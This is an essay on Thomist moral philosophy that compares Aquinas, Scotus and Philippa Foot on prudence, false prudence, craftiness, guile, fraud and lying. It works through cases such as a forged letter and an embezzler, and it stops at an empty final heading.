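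In I-II 57.4, part of *The Distinctions Among the Intellectual Virtues*, Aquinas says that a craft gives a person only the ability to do good work, while prudence gives both the ability and its use. A pianist who refuses to play is still a pianist, but practical reasoning exists for the sake of action, so on his view reasoning that regularly stops short of action has failed in its purpose. *Intelligence and Morality* (Minerd 2018) presents the Thomist Gardeil's reading of I-II 58, on which prudence requires an "efficacious intention" of the end, a desire strong enough to get someone to pursue it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between wishing and intending with a character called Fifi LaRue. When she sees a poster for a Roman holiday and thinks how nice that would be, she only has a wish. Later she forms the intention to go, and then she has to decide between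 a bus and a taxi to the airport. The manager may well wish the residents a peaceful night, but she does not intend to bring it about.

### Scotus and the will that says no

John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan who died in 1308, thought that a person in the manager's position could have prudence. His main discussion is in distinction 36 of the third book of his *Ordinatio*. Osborne explains that Scotus separates prudence from virtue in two ways. First, Scotus divides prudence into parts, one for each moral virtue, so that a just but unchaste man can have all the prudence that belongs to justice. Second, he makes even this partial prudence partly independent of its own virtue, because the agent is free to accept or reject its judgments. The historian Odon Lottin denied that Scotus made the second separation, but Osborne thinks that Stephen Dumont has successfully challenged Lottin's reading.

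Scotus's first reason is that the will is free. He held that it can turn away from what the intellect presents as good, or refrain from willing it. He gave the will two inclinations, one towards the agent's own happiness and one towards what is just, and a person can follow either after reason has reached its judgment. Writers on this side often compared the will to a lord and the intellect to a servant who lights his way with a lamp. On this view, the manager's intellect judges correctly, but she chooses to act otherwise.

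Scotus's second reason is that the will cannot make the intellect err, which bears directly on Aristotle's claim that wickedness deceives. Someone who understands a calculation may dislike the result and stop thinking about it, but her dislike does not make it look false. If moral judgments are like this, a person with a bad will can refuse or ignore the truth and still know it.

Duns Scotus, in *Ordinatio*, distinguishes moral science, which directs action from a distance, from prudence, which directs it from close by. A defender of Aristotle might say that the manager has only the first, a theory of ethics. The manual is more or less moral science, but the judgment "Somebody should sit with Mr Dunne tonight" directs action from close by. Scotus insisted as firmly as Aquinas that a good act must accord with right reason. William of Ockham also held that prudence can exist without virtue,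 as Leite Junior shows in *A relação entre prudência e virtudes morais em Guilherme de Ockham*. *No virtues, no prudence* traces the disagreement to whether practical judgment has the power to move people. Aquinas thinks that it does, and that this power comes from virtue. Scotus denies that judgment has this power, so he has no reason to deny that someone is prudent when her judgments don't move her to act.

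Thomists have two replies. The first is that Scotus divides a single act. On Daniel Westberg's reading of Aquinas, intellect and will work together at every stage, so the intellect does not judge first and the will respond afterwards. The judgment that shapes a choice is part of the choice. If so, the manager's remark about Mr Dunne was not her practical judgment about what to do. Her practical judgment was that a pill would make the night easier, and she acted on it. A Scotist will answer that this redescribes the case to suit the theory, since the manager would sincerely affirm both judgments and say which of them was right.

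The other reply is that bad character eventually spoils judgment. Cajetan's example is a soldier who is ready to face death but loves pleasure, and so prepares badly for battle. The Carmelites of Salamanca, writing around 1631, gave a better example of a man with some money who could pay a creditor, feed his parents, make an offering to God or help the poor. If he has no feeling for his parents, he may give the money to the poor when his parents need it, because he cannot tell which circumstances matter. The Irish Scotist Johannes Poncius answered such arguments by saying that a fully developed virtue holds firm in every circumstance, so a woman who gives up her chastity for money never had perfect chastity, whatever her other vices.

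That exchange was mainly about whether prudence is one virtue or several, but the Carmelites' point applies to the manager. Her verdicts depend on noticing that a restless man is frightened, and people tend to stop noticing what they do not care about. Still, a bad motive is often enough to keep someone attentive. The swindler notices loneliness more quickly than most kind people do because he has a use for it. If the manager's bonus depended on describing residents accurately to inspectors, she might stay as observant as the best nurse. The Carmelites give us reason to expect that indifferent people will usually judge worse, but they do not show that this must be so.

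The Thomist case therefore rests mostly on the first reply. Even there the two schools disagree less than they seem to, since Aquinas already grants true but imperfect prudence to someone who judges rightly about life but fails to command. Scotus would call this prudence without adding "imperfect", because he thinks reason's work is done once it has judged, and the refusal to follow that judgment belongs entirely to the will.

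### Foot on wisdom and cleverness

In her essay "Virtues and Vices" (1978), the British philosopher Philippa Foot agrees with Aristotle and Aquinas that wisdom, unlike cleverness, is concerned only with good ends, and with those of human life in general, such as friendship and bringing up children. On her account, the wise person knows the means to these ends and also knows how much particular ends are worth.

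Since this looks like a description of knowledge, Foot has to explain why wisdom is a virtue and not a talent. She connects wisdom with the will in two ways. First, any ordinary adult who really wants the knowledge that belongs to wisdom can get it, without special training or brilliance. Second, a wise person must want to do the good things she knows how to do.

The manager passes most of this test. She knows how to calm a frightened man and, if we take her at her word, she knows that his comfort is worth more than a quiet shift. That knowledge makes her more than merely clever, so a person can be neither wise nor merely clever. She fails the test only because she does not want to do what she knows how to do. Foot can therefore deny that she is wise without accepting premise 3's claim that she cannot see what is good.

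One could object that this uses one word for two things, and that we should instead call the manager wise and bad. The objection has some force if wisdom is what we want from an adviser, since Mr Dunne's family could safely ask her whether he needs a sedative. But people also look for wisdom in those they entrust things to, and it would not be safe for the family to leave him with her for the night.

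## False prudence as good reasoning towards a wrong end

In II-II 47.13, the article that denies prudence to sinners, Aquinas allows someone like the manager a true but imperfect prudence. The swindler has only false prudence, skill in arranging means to an end that merely appears good.

Aquinas explains in *The Summa Theologica* (1947 translation) that false prudence gets its name from its likeness to true prudence. We call a man a good robber if he is good at robbery, without meaning that he is a good man. In the same way, we can call him a prudent robber because he finds suitable ways to rob people. He arranges things for his end as well as a prudent person does, but his end is bad.

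False prudence requires reasoning well towards a bad end, so a robber who arrives at the bank on a public holiday, when it is closed, does not have it. It does not require wanting evil for its own sake. According to Aquinas, the robber's end is good "not in truth but in appearance", so he pursues it as something good. A swindler who wants to live on the coast with other people's money thinks that this would be a fine life.

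### Three kinds of prudence

True but imperfect prudence aims at something really good, but it can fall short in two ways. A merchant or a sailor may reason well about trade or about bringing a ship to port, but neither of these is the end of human life as a whole. The manager falls short only in command. Perfect prudence takes counsel, judges and commands well for the good of a whole life, and only this is prudence without qualification. *Whether prudence can be in sinners* also settles who can have each kind:

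| Kind of prudence | Example | What it lacks | Who can have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | The "good robber" | A truly good end | Only sinners |
| True but imperfect, limited to one affair | The prudent sailor or businessman | The end of life as a whole | Good and bad people |
| True but imperfect, without command | The manager | An effective command | Only the wicked |
| True and perfect | Someone who reasons and acts well about life as a whole | Nothing | Nobody who is in sin |

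Neither the merchant nor the robber is reasoning about life as a whole, so Aquinas needs some way to tell their ends apart. He gives one in II-II 23.7, an article on charity that Gomes (2025) quotes at length in *A prudência adquirida na Suma de Teologia de Tomás de Aquino*. A particular good is a true good if it can, in itself, be ordered to a person's final good, which for Aquinas is the enjoyment of God, and only an apparent good if it leads away from that. His example of a true particular good is the preservation of a city. By the same test, honest trade is a true good and robbery is only an apparent one.

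In the same Article, Aquinas borrows an illustration from Augustine's *Against Julian* (IV.3). Misers, Augustine says, have a kind of prudence, which they use to think up all sorts of small profits. They also have a kind of justice, since they leave other people's property alone for fear of losing more than they would gain. They are temperate because luxury is expensive, and brave in that, as Horace wrote, they will go through sea, rocks and fire to escape poverty. None of this is true virtue, although someone who saw only the miser's behaviour might well admire him.

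In II-II 55.1, Aquinas says that nobody uses "justice" or "temperance" in a bad sense, because fairness and the restraint of desire are part of what the words mean. "Prudence", however, comes from the Latin for foreseeing, and people can foresee and provide for evil as well as good. The word therefore has a good sense on its own but can take a bad one when something is added to it. Augustine's "justice of misers" fits awkwardly with the claim about justice, unless the phrase means only something that looks like justice, which is how Aquinas takes it.

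Aquinas uses "sinners" to mean people who have lost God's grace. In 47.14 he argues that everyone who has grace also has prudence. He answers the objection that many good people manage their affairs badly by distinguishing two degrees of *industria*, or resourcefulness. Everyone with grace has enough for what salvation requires, but only some have the fuller kind that lets them provide for themselves and others in all matters of human life. A devout widow who has never understood a mortgage can therefore have perfect prudence, while the man who cheats her out of her house has none. Aquinas adds that people with grace who depend on advice can at least see that they need it and tell good advice from bad, though this is optimistic if he means advice about money.

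Pericles is harder to place, since he was neither a robber nor a Christian. Aquinas says in I-II 65.2 that people can acquire virtues by their own actions, for ends within natural human powers, and that many pagans did. But he holds that only virtues given by God direct a person well to the last end without qualification. Scholars disagree about how much virtue this leaves to pagans. In Gomes's survey, Brian Shanley finds that Aquinas credited them with real but imperfect civic virtue. Angela McKay Knobel argues that prudence acquired by practice can unite the other virtues without grace, while Thomas Osborne argues that neither this prudence nor those virtues can exist perfectly without grace. On all three readings, Pericles has more than false prudence, because a well-run city is a true good.

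### Prudence of the flesh

Aquinas connects false prudence with Saint Paul's verse "the prudence of the flesh is death" (Romans 8:6). Paul's Greek word, *phronema*, means a mindset rather than a skill, but the Latin Bible translates it as *prudentia*, which allowed Aquinas to read the verse alongside Aristotle. In the next verse, as Aquinas quotes it, this prudence is an enemy to God.

Luke 16:8 also seems to count against Aquinas. There Christ says that the children of this world are more prudent "in their generation" than the children of light, which suggests that sinners can have prudence. The remark follows a parable about a steward who is about to lose his post. The steward lets his master's debtors record smaller debts so that they will take him in afterwards, and the master commends him for acting prudently. Aquinas answers that the saying is about false prudence, and that "in their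 generation" qualifies the praise.

*Question 55. Vices opposed to prudence by way of resemblance*, in New Advent's English version, begins with two Articles on prudence of the flesh. In the strict sense, a man has it if he treats bodily goods as the last end of his life. Aquinas extends the phrase to money and other worldly goods because he thinks we want external things for the sake of the flesh.

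False prudence is a mortal sin, which turns a person away from God, or a venial one, which does not, depending on how much of the person's life it governs. Suppose a man retires and arranges everything around his meals. He picks friends who cook well, moves house to be near a good restaurant, and stops visiting his sister in hospital because the visiting hours clash with lunch. Aquinas holds that nobody can have several last ends at once, so if this man's last end is his own pleasure, it is not God, and his sin is mortal.

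His brother is merely too fond of oysters. He takes a slower train home on Fridays because it stops near an oyster bar, but he would give up oysters if his wife needed him at home. He wants a pleasure more than he should but doesn't order his life to it, and the trouble he takes to get it is a venial sin. A neighbour plans his meals as carefully as either of them because his doctor has told him to avoid salt. He cares for his body as a means to an end, so he has no prudence of the flesh. New Advent's translation compares the body to an instrument, which a person may love lawfully if he directs it to the good of the soul.

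Modest ambitions do not by themselves make a robber's sin venial. The venial case concerns an excessive liking for some pleasure, and Aquinas says that a sin against prudence is gravest when the matter is very grave. Taking someone's savings wrongs them seriously even if the thief plans to do it only once.

The argument about the retired man assumes that nobody has two last ends. Many people seem to want several things for their own sakes, such as their children's happiness, their work and their comfort, and have never settled which they would sacrifice. Aquinas can reply that a forced choice would settle it. But if some people would choose differently from one month to the next, the difference between the two brothers is partly a matter of degree, and the line between mortal and venial sin is harder to draw than he suggests.

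Aquinas holds that a man with prudence of the flesh can still convert, although Paul also writes that this prudence "cannot be subject to the law of God". The prudence itself cannot become obedient, but the man can lose it, just as a hot thing can become cold although heat cannot. On this account, better planning does not correct false prudence. A swindler who plans more carefully gets better at swindling, but he can become prudent only by adopting a different end.

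### How Aristotle's two words reached Aquinas

Aquinas knew no Greek, and for a long time Latin readers had little of the *Ethics*. *Robert Grosseteste and the Fluid History of the Latin Nicomachean Ethics* (Beullens, 2023) traces the earliest Latin version to Burgundio of Pisa in the twelfth century. Mainly Book I, Book II and some of Book III circulated, so most of its readers never saw the chapter on cleverness. In the 1240s Robert Grosseteste, the bishop of Lincoln, produced a Latin text of all ten books, with translations of Greek commentaries and his own notes. Albert the Great lectured on this version in Cologne between 1248 and 1252, and Aquinas was one of his students. *Prudence in Aristotle and St. Thomas Aquinas* (Roche, 2005) dates Aquinas's own commentary on the *Ethics* to 1271 and 1272, about when he was writing this part of the *Summa*.

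Aquinas writes Aristotle's word for cleverness, *deinotes*, as *deinotica* or *dinotica*, the Greek word in Latin letters. For *panourgia*, villainy, he uses *astutia*, a Latin word usually translated into English as "craftiness". In his commentary, he describes *dinotica* as a kind of ingenuity that discovers ways to reach an end. When the intention is bad, he calls it *astutia*, "which implies evil as prudence implies good", in the translation Roche quotes.

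In the commentary, Aquinas also interprets two sentences that translators still disagree about. Like Peters after him, he takes Aristotle to mean that we call both prudent and crafty people ingenious, and he identifies the eye of the soul with this ingenuity. In the *Summa* he adds his own claim that *deinotica* is "natural" resourcefulness. His word for resourcefulness is *industria*, which he also applies to the widow and her affairs in the next Article. In VI.12 Aristotle calls cleverness a power but doesn't say that people are born with it, though he compares it with natural virtue in the next chapter.

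### Is craftiness the same as false prudence?

Aquinas seems to give two incompatible accounts of *astutia*. In a reply at the end of 47.13, he says that sinners lack prudence but may have *deinotica*, which can serve good or evil, or *astutia*, which serves only evil. He attributes this distinction to Aristotle's *Ethics* VI.12 and equates *astutia* with what he has already called false prudence or prudence of the flesh. In 55.3, however, he defines *astutia* as the use of counterfeit means to reach an end, "whether good or evil", and concludes that it is a different sin from prudence of the flesh. He again cites Book VI of the *Ethics*, and the English version gives the same chapter.

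The conflict is easy to miss in English because the 1947 translation renders the same Latin word, *astutia*, as "cunning" in the first passage and "craftiness" in the second. It also adds the Greek word *panourgia* in brackets to the first passage, although Aquinas did not write it. If *astutia* has a single meaning, the crafty person aims only at evil and yet sometimes aims at good.

Aquinas defends the distinction in 55.3 by a comparison with theoretical reasoning. A person can go wrong there by accepting a false conclusion that looks true, or by starting from false premises that look true. A bad end is like the false conclusion, and counterfeit means are like the false premises. False premises sometimes lead to a true conclusion, and counterfeit means can likewise serve a good end. (In II-II 23.7 he compares an end with a first principle, as Aristotle does. Here he treats the end as the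 place where someone arrives.)

One way to remove the conflict is to let "false prudence" cover both faults. Aquinas gives some support for this in 55.3, where he explains why Pope Gregory the Great listed hiding one's thoughts and making falsehood look like truth under the wisdom of this world. Aquinas says Gregory used "worldly prudence" for everything that can belong to false prudence, including craftiness. A handbook from the Catholic Treasury Network likewise calls prudence of the flesh, craftiness, guile and fraud all "sins of false prudence". Farrell, in *A Companion to the Summa, Volume III*, instead puts craftiness, guile and fraud under carnal prudence, which is close to the reply in 47.13 but hard to reconcile with 55.3. The wider use of "false prudence" is also a problem because Aquinas introduced the term for people with a bad end, and a woman who forges a letter to get a refugee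 across a border may have a good one.

A better solution is that *astutia* has two senses. In 47.13 Aquinas is reporting Aristotle, for whom *panourgia* is cleverness with a bad target, and false prudence is the right name for that in Aquinas's own scheme. In 55.3 he defines a sin that Aristotle had not distinguished, and uses the same Latin word for it. He does cite Aristotle there, but only for the claim that the word properly has a bad sense, which is true on either definition. One word could easily cover both faults because they usually occur together. Aquinas observes in 55.4 that people with evil purposes mostly choose deceitful methods because open violence is harder.

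If this is right, Aristotle's villain corresponds to Aquinas's man of false prudence, despite the Latin vocabulary. The villain of VI.12 has a bad target, and Aristotle does not say there whether the villain uses honest or dishonest means to hit it.

### An embezzler, an official and a chess player

A hospital bookkeeper has moved four hundred pounds a month into her own account for eleven years. She never takes a holiday, because a substitute might look at the ledgers, and she is scrupulous about the petty cash, because people notice it. Her honesty in small things is the kind of justice Augustine attributes to misers. If she steals to live in comfort, she has false prudence, and if she orders her life to comfort, she has prudence of the flesh in the full sense.

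Now suppose the bookkeeper uses the money to pay for her brother's medical treatment. When she works out how to take it without the auditor noticing, the end of her reasoning is theft. Aquinas treats robbery as the end in the same way when he describes the prudent robber, although nobody robs for the sake of robbing. When she works out how to pay for the treatment, the end is her brother's health. That is a true good, so the false ledgers might seem to make her crafty, with a good end and bad means. Both descriptions fit the same eleven years, and Aquinas does not say which should decide the case. False prudence in the sense of his robber example therefore describes a piece of reasoning, and someone may have it about one thing and not another. It describes a whole life only when the last end is wrong.

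The official is harder to place because much of what he does is useful. Imagine an engineer who keeps a capital city's water clean under a dictator who sends his opponents to camps. *La virtud de la prudencia segun Tomas de Aquino II* (1999) collects what Aquinas says about such regimes. He says that a tyrant turns everything in the realm to his own advantage, and that being a good citizen under just any regime is not the same as being a good man. The engineer still has the true but imperfect prudence of the sailor, rather than false prudence, because the test in 23.7 is whether an end can *in itself* be ordered to the final good, and clean water can, whatever the dictator gains from it. This holds as long as the engineer's work really is supplying water and he isn't deciding which districts should go without.

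A colleague who draws up deportation lists with the same care has false prudence. He may say that he only carries out other people's decisions. In 47.12, Aquinas says that a slave, as a slave, is his master's instrument and does not take counsel, but that as a rational being he does take counsel, and commands himself even if he commands nobody else. The same is true of a clerk, who has to work out for himself how to find the people on the list.

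This clerk may also be sincere. Perhaps he believes that the deportations will make his country safe, lives in a rented room and wants nothing for himself. His sincerity may affect how much we blame him, but he still has false prudence, which consists in taking an apparent good for a true one. "Prudence of the flesh" is a strange name for what he has, though, because Aquinas stretches "flesh" to include worldly goods on the ground that we want them for the body's sake, and the clerk does not want them. In 55.1 Aquinas also mentions the "earthly, sensual and devilish" wisdom of James 3:15 and allows a threefold prudence to match. He had explained in Question 45 that wisdom is devilish when someone places his end in some kind of superiority. That describes a man who lives for the supremacy of his nation better than love of food or money does, so false prudence has to be wider than prudence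 of the flesh, even though Aquinas treats the two as the same in 47.13.

The chess player seems at first to be like Aquinas's general, who is prudent in warfare. Playing a memorised opening involves no counsel, and so no prudence, but a player twenty moves into a game usually has to deliberate. Winning is a harmless end that can have a place in a good life, so the player would have true but imperfect prudence.

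Chess skill passes Aristotle's test for a craft, since a grandmaster who deliberately loses to her nephew is no worse at chess for it. Navigation is also a craft, yet Aquinas calls his sailor prudent. A skill can involve both craft and prudence if the craft is the ability to find good moves and prudence is using that ability for the sake of the game. A player who sees the winning move but throws the game away out of boredom still has the craft, but he has not been prudent about chess.

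Neither description depends on what else the player cares about, but false prudence does. Suppose a man sells his house to pay for tournaments, loses touch with his children, and would give up anything else before he gave up winning. He has made a small good into his last end, as the retired man did with lunch. He may play the same moves as a schoolteacher who enjoys a weekly game, so someone who watched only the board could not tell them apart.

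## Craftiness, guile and fraud as the use of false means

A person can also go wrong while pursuing something that really is good. Suppose a woman is sure that her husband is ill because he has been losing weight since the spring. After asking him for months to see a doctor, she forges a letter from his pension fund saying that his payments will stop unless he has a medical examination. He goes, and the doctor finds a tumour early enough to remove it.

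Unlike Aquinas's robber, the wife sought a true good, her husband's health. But she got him to the doctor by a trick, which is craftiness (*astutia*) in the strict sense Aquinas gives the word in II-II 55.3.

### False conclusions and false premises

Aquinas compares a bad end to a false conclusion in theoretical reasoning, and counterfeit means to false premises. Someone who watches the sun cross the sky and concludes that it circles the earth has reached a false conclusion that looks true. Someone who argues that whales are fish, that all fish live in water, and that whales therefore live in water has reached a true conclusion from a false premise, and that premise will mislead him when he asks how whales breathe. The wife's case is like the second one, because her end is good but she has left her husband with a false belief about his pension fund, and he may act on it later.

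Aquinas uses the comparison to answer an objection. The objector says that a crafty man with a good end does not seem to sin, while one with a bad end commits the sin of prudence of the flesh, so craftiness is not a separate sin. Aquinas replies that a good end does not excuse the crafty man, because people should reach good ends by true means. He makes the same comparison in II-II 51.1, in *Of The Virtues Which Are Connected With Prudence*, where his example is people who rob to give alms. He says that someone who finds evil means to a good end does not deliberate well.

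The comparison is imperfect because the man with the whales believes his false premise, while the wife knows who wrote the letter. Her husband is the one who reasons from something false. Aquinas describes crafty means as *simulatis et apparentibus*, pretended and merely apparent, and a pretence requires someone who knows better. If a hoaxer had sent the letter and the wife had passed it on in good faith, she would have been mistaken but not crafty. Aquinas could reply that she is deceived too, since forging a letter looks to her like an acceptable way to get her husband examined. But he would still have to show that it is unacceptable, because the forged letter did get the husband to a doctor, whereas a false premise cannot give the man knowledge about whales.

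Aquinas gives the missing argument in his discussion of lying (II-II 110, *Question 110. Lying* in English). He quotes the early Christian writer known as Dionysius, who held that a thing is good only if everything about it is right, and that a single defect makes it bad. On this principle, a good end cannot make up for a bad means. Aquinas argues that lying is bad in itself because words are by nature signs of what a person thinks, and it is unnatural to use them to signify something else.

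Anyone who judges actions by their results will reject this and congratulate the wife. Aquinas forbids lying even in a stronger case than hers, to prevent a murder, because he thinks a lie is wrong apart from the damage it does. He is answering the argument that a false belief does less harm than a killing, so one may lie to prevent a killing, just as a surgeon may cut off a limb to save the body. But he allows that the better the purpose of a lie, the smaller the sin. The midwives in Exodus lied to Pharaoh to protect the Hebrew babies, and God rewarded them. Aquinas says God rewarded them for their fear of God and their kindness, not for the lie. He would presumably say something similar about the wife, who acted out of love and did a small wrong.

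Aquinas divides the vices opposed to prudence into those that come from lacking what prudence needs and those that come from abusing it. Craftiness is an abuse, and the wife's fault is craftiness, not stupidity. To forge a convincing letter, she had to remember how the fund writes and foresee what would frighten her husband. Love (2019), in *Aquinas's 'Integral Parts of Prudence' as a Resource for Human Formation*, says that misdirected prudence opposes the virtue "by a kind of excess". This is misleading if it suggests that she planned too much, since she could have planned just as carefully without deceiving anyone.

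### Planning a deception and carrying it out

Craftiness in the strict sense is thinking up counterfeit means, and guile (*dolus*) is carrying out such a plan by words or deeds. The wife commits guile when she posts the letter, but if she had drafted it and then burned it, she would have been crafty without committing guile. A verse in Sirach speaks of a man whose heart is full of guile, but Aquinas takes this to mean that the man is devising deceptions.

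Aquinas associates guile mainly with speech because, as Augustine says, words are the most important signs people use to communicate. He calls deception by deeds fraud (*fraus*). If the wife had sent a friend in a suit to weigh her husband and write the figure on a clipboard, the visit would have been fraud, and also guile, since guile includes both words and deeds. The man who designed brilliant frauds but stammered when he had to carry them out had craftiness, while his partner, who could talk his way past any question, had the guile.

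All of this depends on what a person intends. One objection is that Proverbs speaks of people who practise frauds against their own souls, yet nobody uses craftiness against himself. In New Advent's version, Aquinas answers that such people intend no harm to themselves, and that God's justice turns their plots back on them. Another objection cites Saint Paul, who asks the Corinthians why they do not put up with being defrauded. Aquinas says Paul is telling them to bear their losses patiently, not to be gullible.

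A mugger who shows a man a knife and asks for his wallet does evil without craftiness or guile, because the knife is real and the victim understands what is happening. Aquinas thinks open violence like this is rarer than deceit because it is harder.

He offers no evidence for this, but it is plausible for people who are no stronger than those they wrong. A man who sees a robber coming can run, shout or hit back, whereas the retired teachers helped the swindler by writing the cheques themselves. It is less plausible for the strong, since a king with an army may find it easier to take his neighbour's field than to forge a deed.

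Open robbery for the sake of almsgiving is hard to classify in this scheme. The robber has a good end, so he does not have false prudence, and he pretends nothing, so he is not crafty by the definition in 55.3. In New Advent's *Question 69. Sins committed against justice*, Aquinas seems to define craftiness more broadly, as the use of unlawful means that do not suit the end, which would include the robber. But Aquinas immediately adds that people exercise craftiness by fraud and guile, so it is better to keep the narrower definition and say that the robber deliberates badly in some other way.

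### Shrewdness and the craftiness of serpents

Aquinas treats shrewdness (*solertia*) as part of prudence, although "shrewd" and "crafty" are close in meaning in English. A person can get a right estimate of what to do by learning it from others or discovering it himself, and shrewdness is a talent for discovering it quickly. In CCEL's online library of Christian classics, *Whether shrewdness is part of prudence?* translates one definition as "an easy and rapid conjecture in finding the middle term". The middle term is the link between the two things in an argument. In an example Aquinas takes from Aristotle, someone sees that two men are friends and reckons that they share an enemy.

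Shrewdness matters most when there is no time to deliberate. A nurse in a restaurant sees a man at the next table stop talking and put his hand to his throat, and she knows he is choking before his wife notices anything. Aquinas accepts Aristotle's view that good counsel may be slow, but adds that a person sometimes has to act without warning.

Craftiness differs from shrewdness in that it concerns the kind of means someone uses rather than how they arrive at it. The swindler was crafty but not quick, since he took three years over his fraud. A boy who breaks a vase and immediately blames the cat is both crafty and quick. Aquinas still could not strictly call him shrewd, because shrewdness means finding the *right* estimate. The boy has only the quick wits that a shrewd person also needs.

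In the Latin Bible that Aquinas read, Proverbs 1:4 offers to give *astutia*, or craftiness, to the young. This seems to imply that craftiness is not a sin, since Scripture does not encourage anyone to sin. Aquinas answers, with support from Augustine, that people sometimes use the word loosely in a good sense because craftiness resembles prudence. Augustine says in *Letter CLXVII* that other vices also pass for virtues: stinginess looks like frugality, the desire for revenge looks like justice, and obstinacy looks like firmness. He adds that he is using *astutia* for the vice, although Scripture often uses it for something good, as when Christ tells his disciples to be as crafty as serpents. He found this good sense very common among Christians but very rare among pagan authors, though he quotes one case from Sallust's history of the conspirator Catiline.

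When Aquinas says that the bad sense is the proper one, he sides with Aristotle against a usage that Christian readers knew well. The choice is reasonable, because he needed a name for the vice and could already call the good quality prudence.

Gregory describes the wisdom of this world, which Aquinas takes to include craftiness, in his commentary on a verse in Job about people who laugh at the simplicity of a just man. Gregory says that young people learn this wisdom by practice and that children pay to learn it.

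His list of what it involves groups together things that Aquinas elsewhere distinguishes. Making a falsehood look true is exactly the wife's fault, but hiding one's thoughts can be innocent, and Aquinas thinks a prudent person sometimes ought to do it.

### Lies, silence and ambushes

Aquinas's definition of a lie helps show where innocent concealment stops. In II-II 110.1, he distinguishes the falsity of what someone says, the intention to say something false, and the intention to deceive. Only the intention to say something false makes a statement a lie. A woman who repeats a false rumour she believes has not lied, but a man who tells his rival that the train leaves from platform four, thinking that it leaves from platform nine, has lied even if platform four turns out to be right.

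Augustine defined a lie as a false statement made with the intent to deceive, and Aquinas quotes this definition in the same Article. But he holds that deceiving someone completes a lie and is not part of what makes it one. He compares a lie without deception to a heavy object held up in a high place, which is still heavy although it does not fall. *Aquinas on the Nature of Lying* offers a limited defence of his account, and ordinary usage supports it in some cases. A witness who denies what everyone in court has just watched him do on film does not expect anyone to believe him, but most people would say he is lying.

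Someone can therefore lie without being crafty, because craftiness always involves counterfeit means to some end. A dinner guest who says he once wrestled a bear, and expects only laughter, has told what Aquinas calls a humorous lie. A habitual liar who enjoys lying is not using it as a means to anything else. It is less clear whether someone can be crafty without lying. A grocer who puts a doctored weight on the scales says nothing, but Aquinas counts any sign, even a nod, as a "word" for this purpose, so the weight may be a lie too. In 69.2 he says that fraud and guile "have the force of a lie".

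Aquinas's main example of innocent concealment is an ambush. In II-II 40.3, CCEL's *Whether it is lawful to lay ambushes in war?*, he says that it is always wrong to deceive someone by telling him something false or breaking a promise to him, even if he is an enemy in a just war. But an enemy can also be deceived because we have not told him our plans, and we are not always obliged to reveal them. Learning to hide one's plans is part of a soldier's training. Aquinas even denies that an ambush is properly a deception, arguing that it would be unreasonable to want nobody ever to hide anything from us.

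Aquinas treats a man on trial in a similar way. The accused must truthfully answer any question the judge is entitled to ask, even if the answer condemns him. If the judge has no right to ask, the accused may stay silent or appeal to a higher court, but he may not lie. He also may not appeal merely to delay a just sentence. Silence is lawful only when the other person has no right to an answer, and using it well then belongs to prudence.

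The wife could have concealed something too. One of her husband's army friends had the same illness two years ago. She could have asked the friend to take her husband fishing and talk about having been ill, without telling her husband that the trip was her idea. If he had asked her whether it was, she could have changed the subject, but Aquinas would not have let her deny it.

Some of Aquinas's examples make it hard to draw the line between concealing and deceiving. He defends ambushes by citing God's command that Joshua lay one for the city of Ai. In the biblical story, Joshua's main force also pretends to flee to draw the defenders out. This goes beyond silence and seems to be a false sign given through action, but Aquinas does not discuss it in this Article.

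Another difficult case is Abraham, who told the Egyptians that Sarah was his sister. She was his father's daughter, but she was also his wife. Aquinas says that Abraham wished to hide the truth without lying, but Abraham meant the Egyptians to conclude that she was not his wife. If that is allowed, the wife in the forgery example could write a letter in which every sentence is true and which still leaves her husband worried about his pension. She would not be lying by Aquinas's definition, but her means would be as deceptive as the forgery. I am inclined to call both letters crafty on the definition in 55.3, and Aquinas would then need a further reason to excuse Abraham.

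### Why Aquinas blames covetousness

In II-II 55.8, Aquinas traces craftiness, guile, fraud and prudence of the flesh chiefly to covetousness, the excessive love of possessing wealth. Gregory had already called fraud a daughter of covetousness, and Aquinas adds that all these vices involve a bad use of reason. Among the moral virtues, justice shows the right use of reason most clearly because it belongs to the will, which he calls the rational appetite. The wrong use of reason should therefore appear most clearly in the vices opposed to justice, and he regards covetousness as the chief of these.

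CCEL's *Whether treachery, fraud, falsehood, perjury, restlessness, violence, and insensibility to mercy*, a translation of II-II 118.8, explains how covetousness leads to these vices. A covetous man is too attached to what he has, so he feels no pity for the poor, and he is too eager for more, so he is never at rest. To get other people's property he uses either force or deceit. Deceit in words is falsehood, or perjury if he swears to it. Deceit in deeds is fraud when it concerns things and treachery when it concerns persons, as when Judas betrayed Christ for money. Since covetousness on this account leads to violence as well as fraud, it cannot by itself explain why someone is crafty.

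Aquinas also has to explain why craftiness, guile and fraud do not come from other vices. One objector proposes lust, and quotes Aristotle's remark that Venus is full of guile. Aquinas answers that lust overwhelms reason completely, whereas a crafty person is still using his. He says Venus resembles a deceiver only because she carries people away suddenly. This may be true of a moment of passion, but affairs can last for years. A man who hides an affair by keeping a second phone and inventing a weekly badminton match is planning as carefully as an embezzler. Aquinas says only that these vices do not come *directly* from lust, so he could reply that the man must have cooled down enough to think, but lust still gives him the end that his planning serves.

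Aquinas is more convincing about anger. An angry man acts suddenly and wants his victim to know who is hurting him, so Aquinas attributes a murder plotted in secret to hatred.

Another objector suggests pride and vainglory as the source of these vices, because they are vices of the mind and craftiness uses the mind. Aquinas replies that a great-souled man prefers to act openly, and that using tricks shows a small soul. Because pride imitates greatness of soul, a proud man avoids fraud, while a covetous man uses it because he wants profit and cares little for excellence.

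This fits a proud person who would rather lose at chess than cheat, but not a scientist who invents her data because she cannot bear to come second. She wants other people to think her excellent, which she can achieve by fraud. Her vice is vainglory, which the objector mentioned and Aquinas's reply leaves out. One could call her covetous of reputation, but then Aquinas could no longer contrast covetousness with the love of excellence as he does here. The wife forged her letter out of love for her husband. Covetousness is therefore at most the usual source of craftiness, which is consistent with the word "chiefly".

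The link with justice also explains what the Law of Moses forbids. In *Of The Precepts Relating To Prudence* (II-II 56.2), Aquinas says that precepts concern what is due to someone, and that justice is the virtue most concerned with this. The Ten Commandments therefore contain no precept directly about prudence. The Law does forbid people to use craftiness to wrong somebody, for example by slandering him or stealing his goods. It also has a special rule against keeping a large and a small weight in the same bag, which Aquinas explains by saying that people practise guile and fraud mostly in buying and selling.

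A trader who uses the small weight gives his customer less than a full pound, so the customer has a claim against him whatever his motive. If the trader plans to cheat customers but never carries out the plan, he takes nothing from anyone. The wife is a harder case for such a law, because her letter deprived her husband of the truth but of nothing else.

### Four cases

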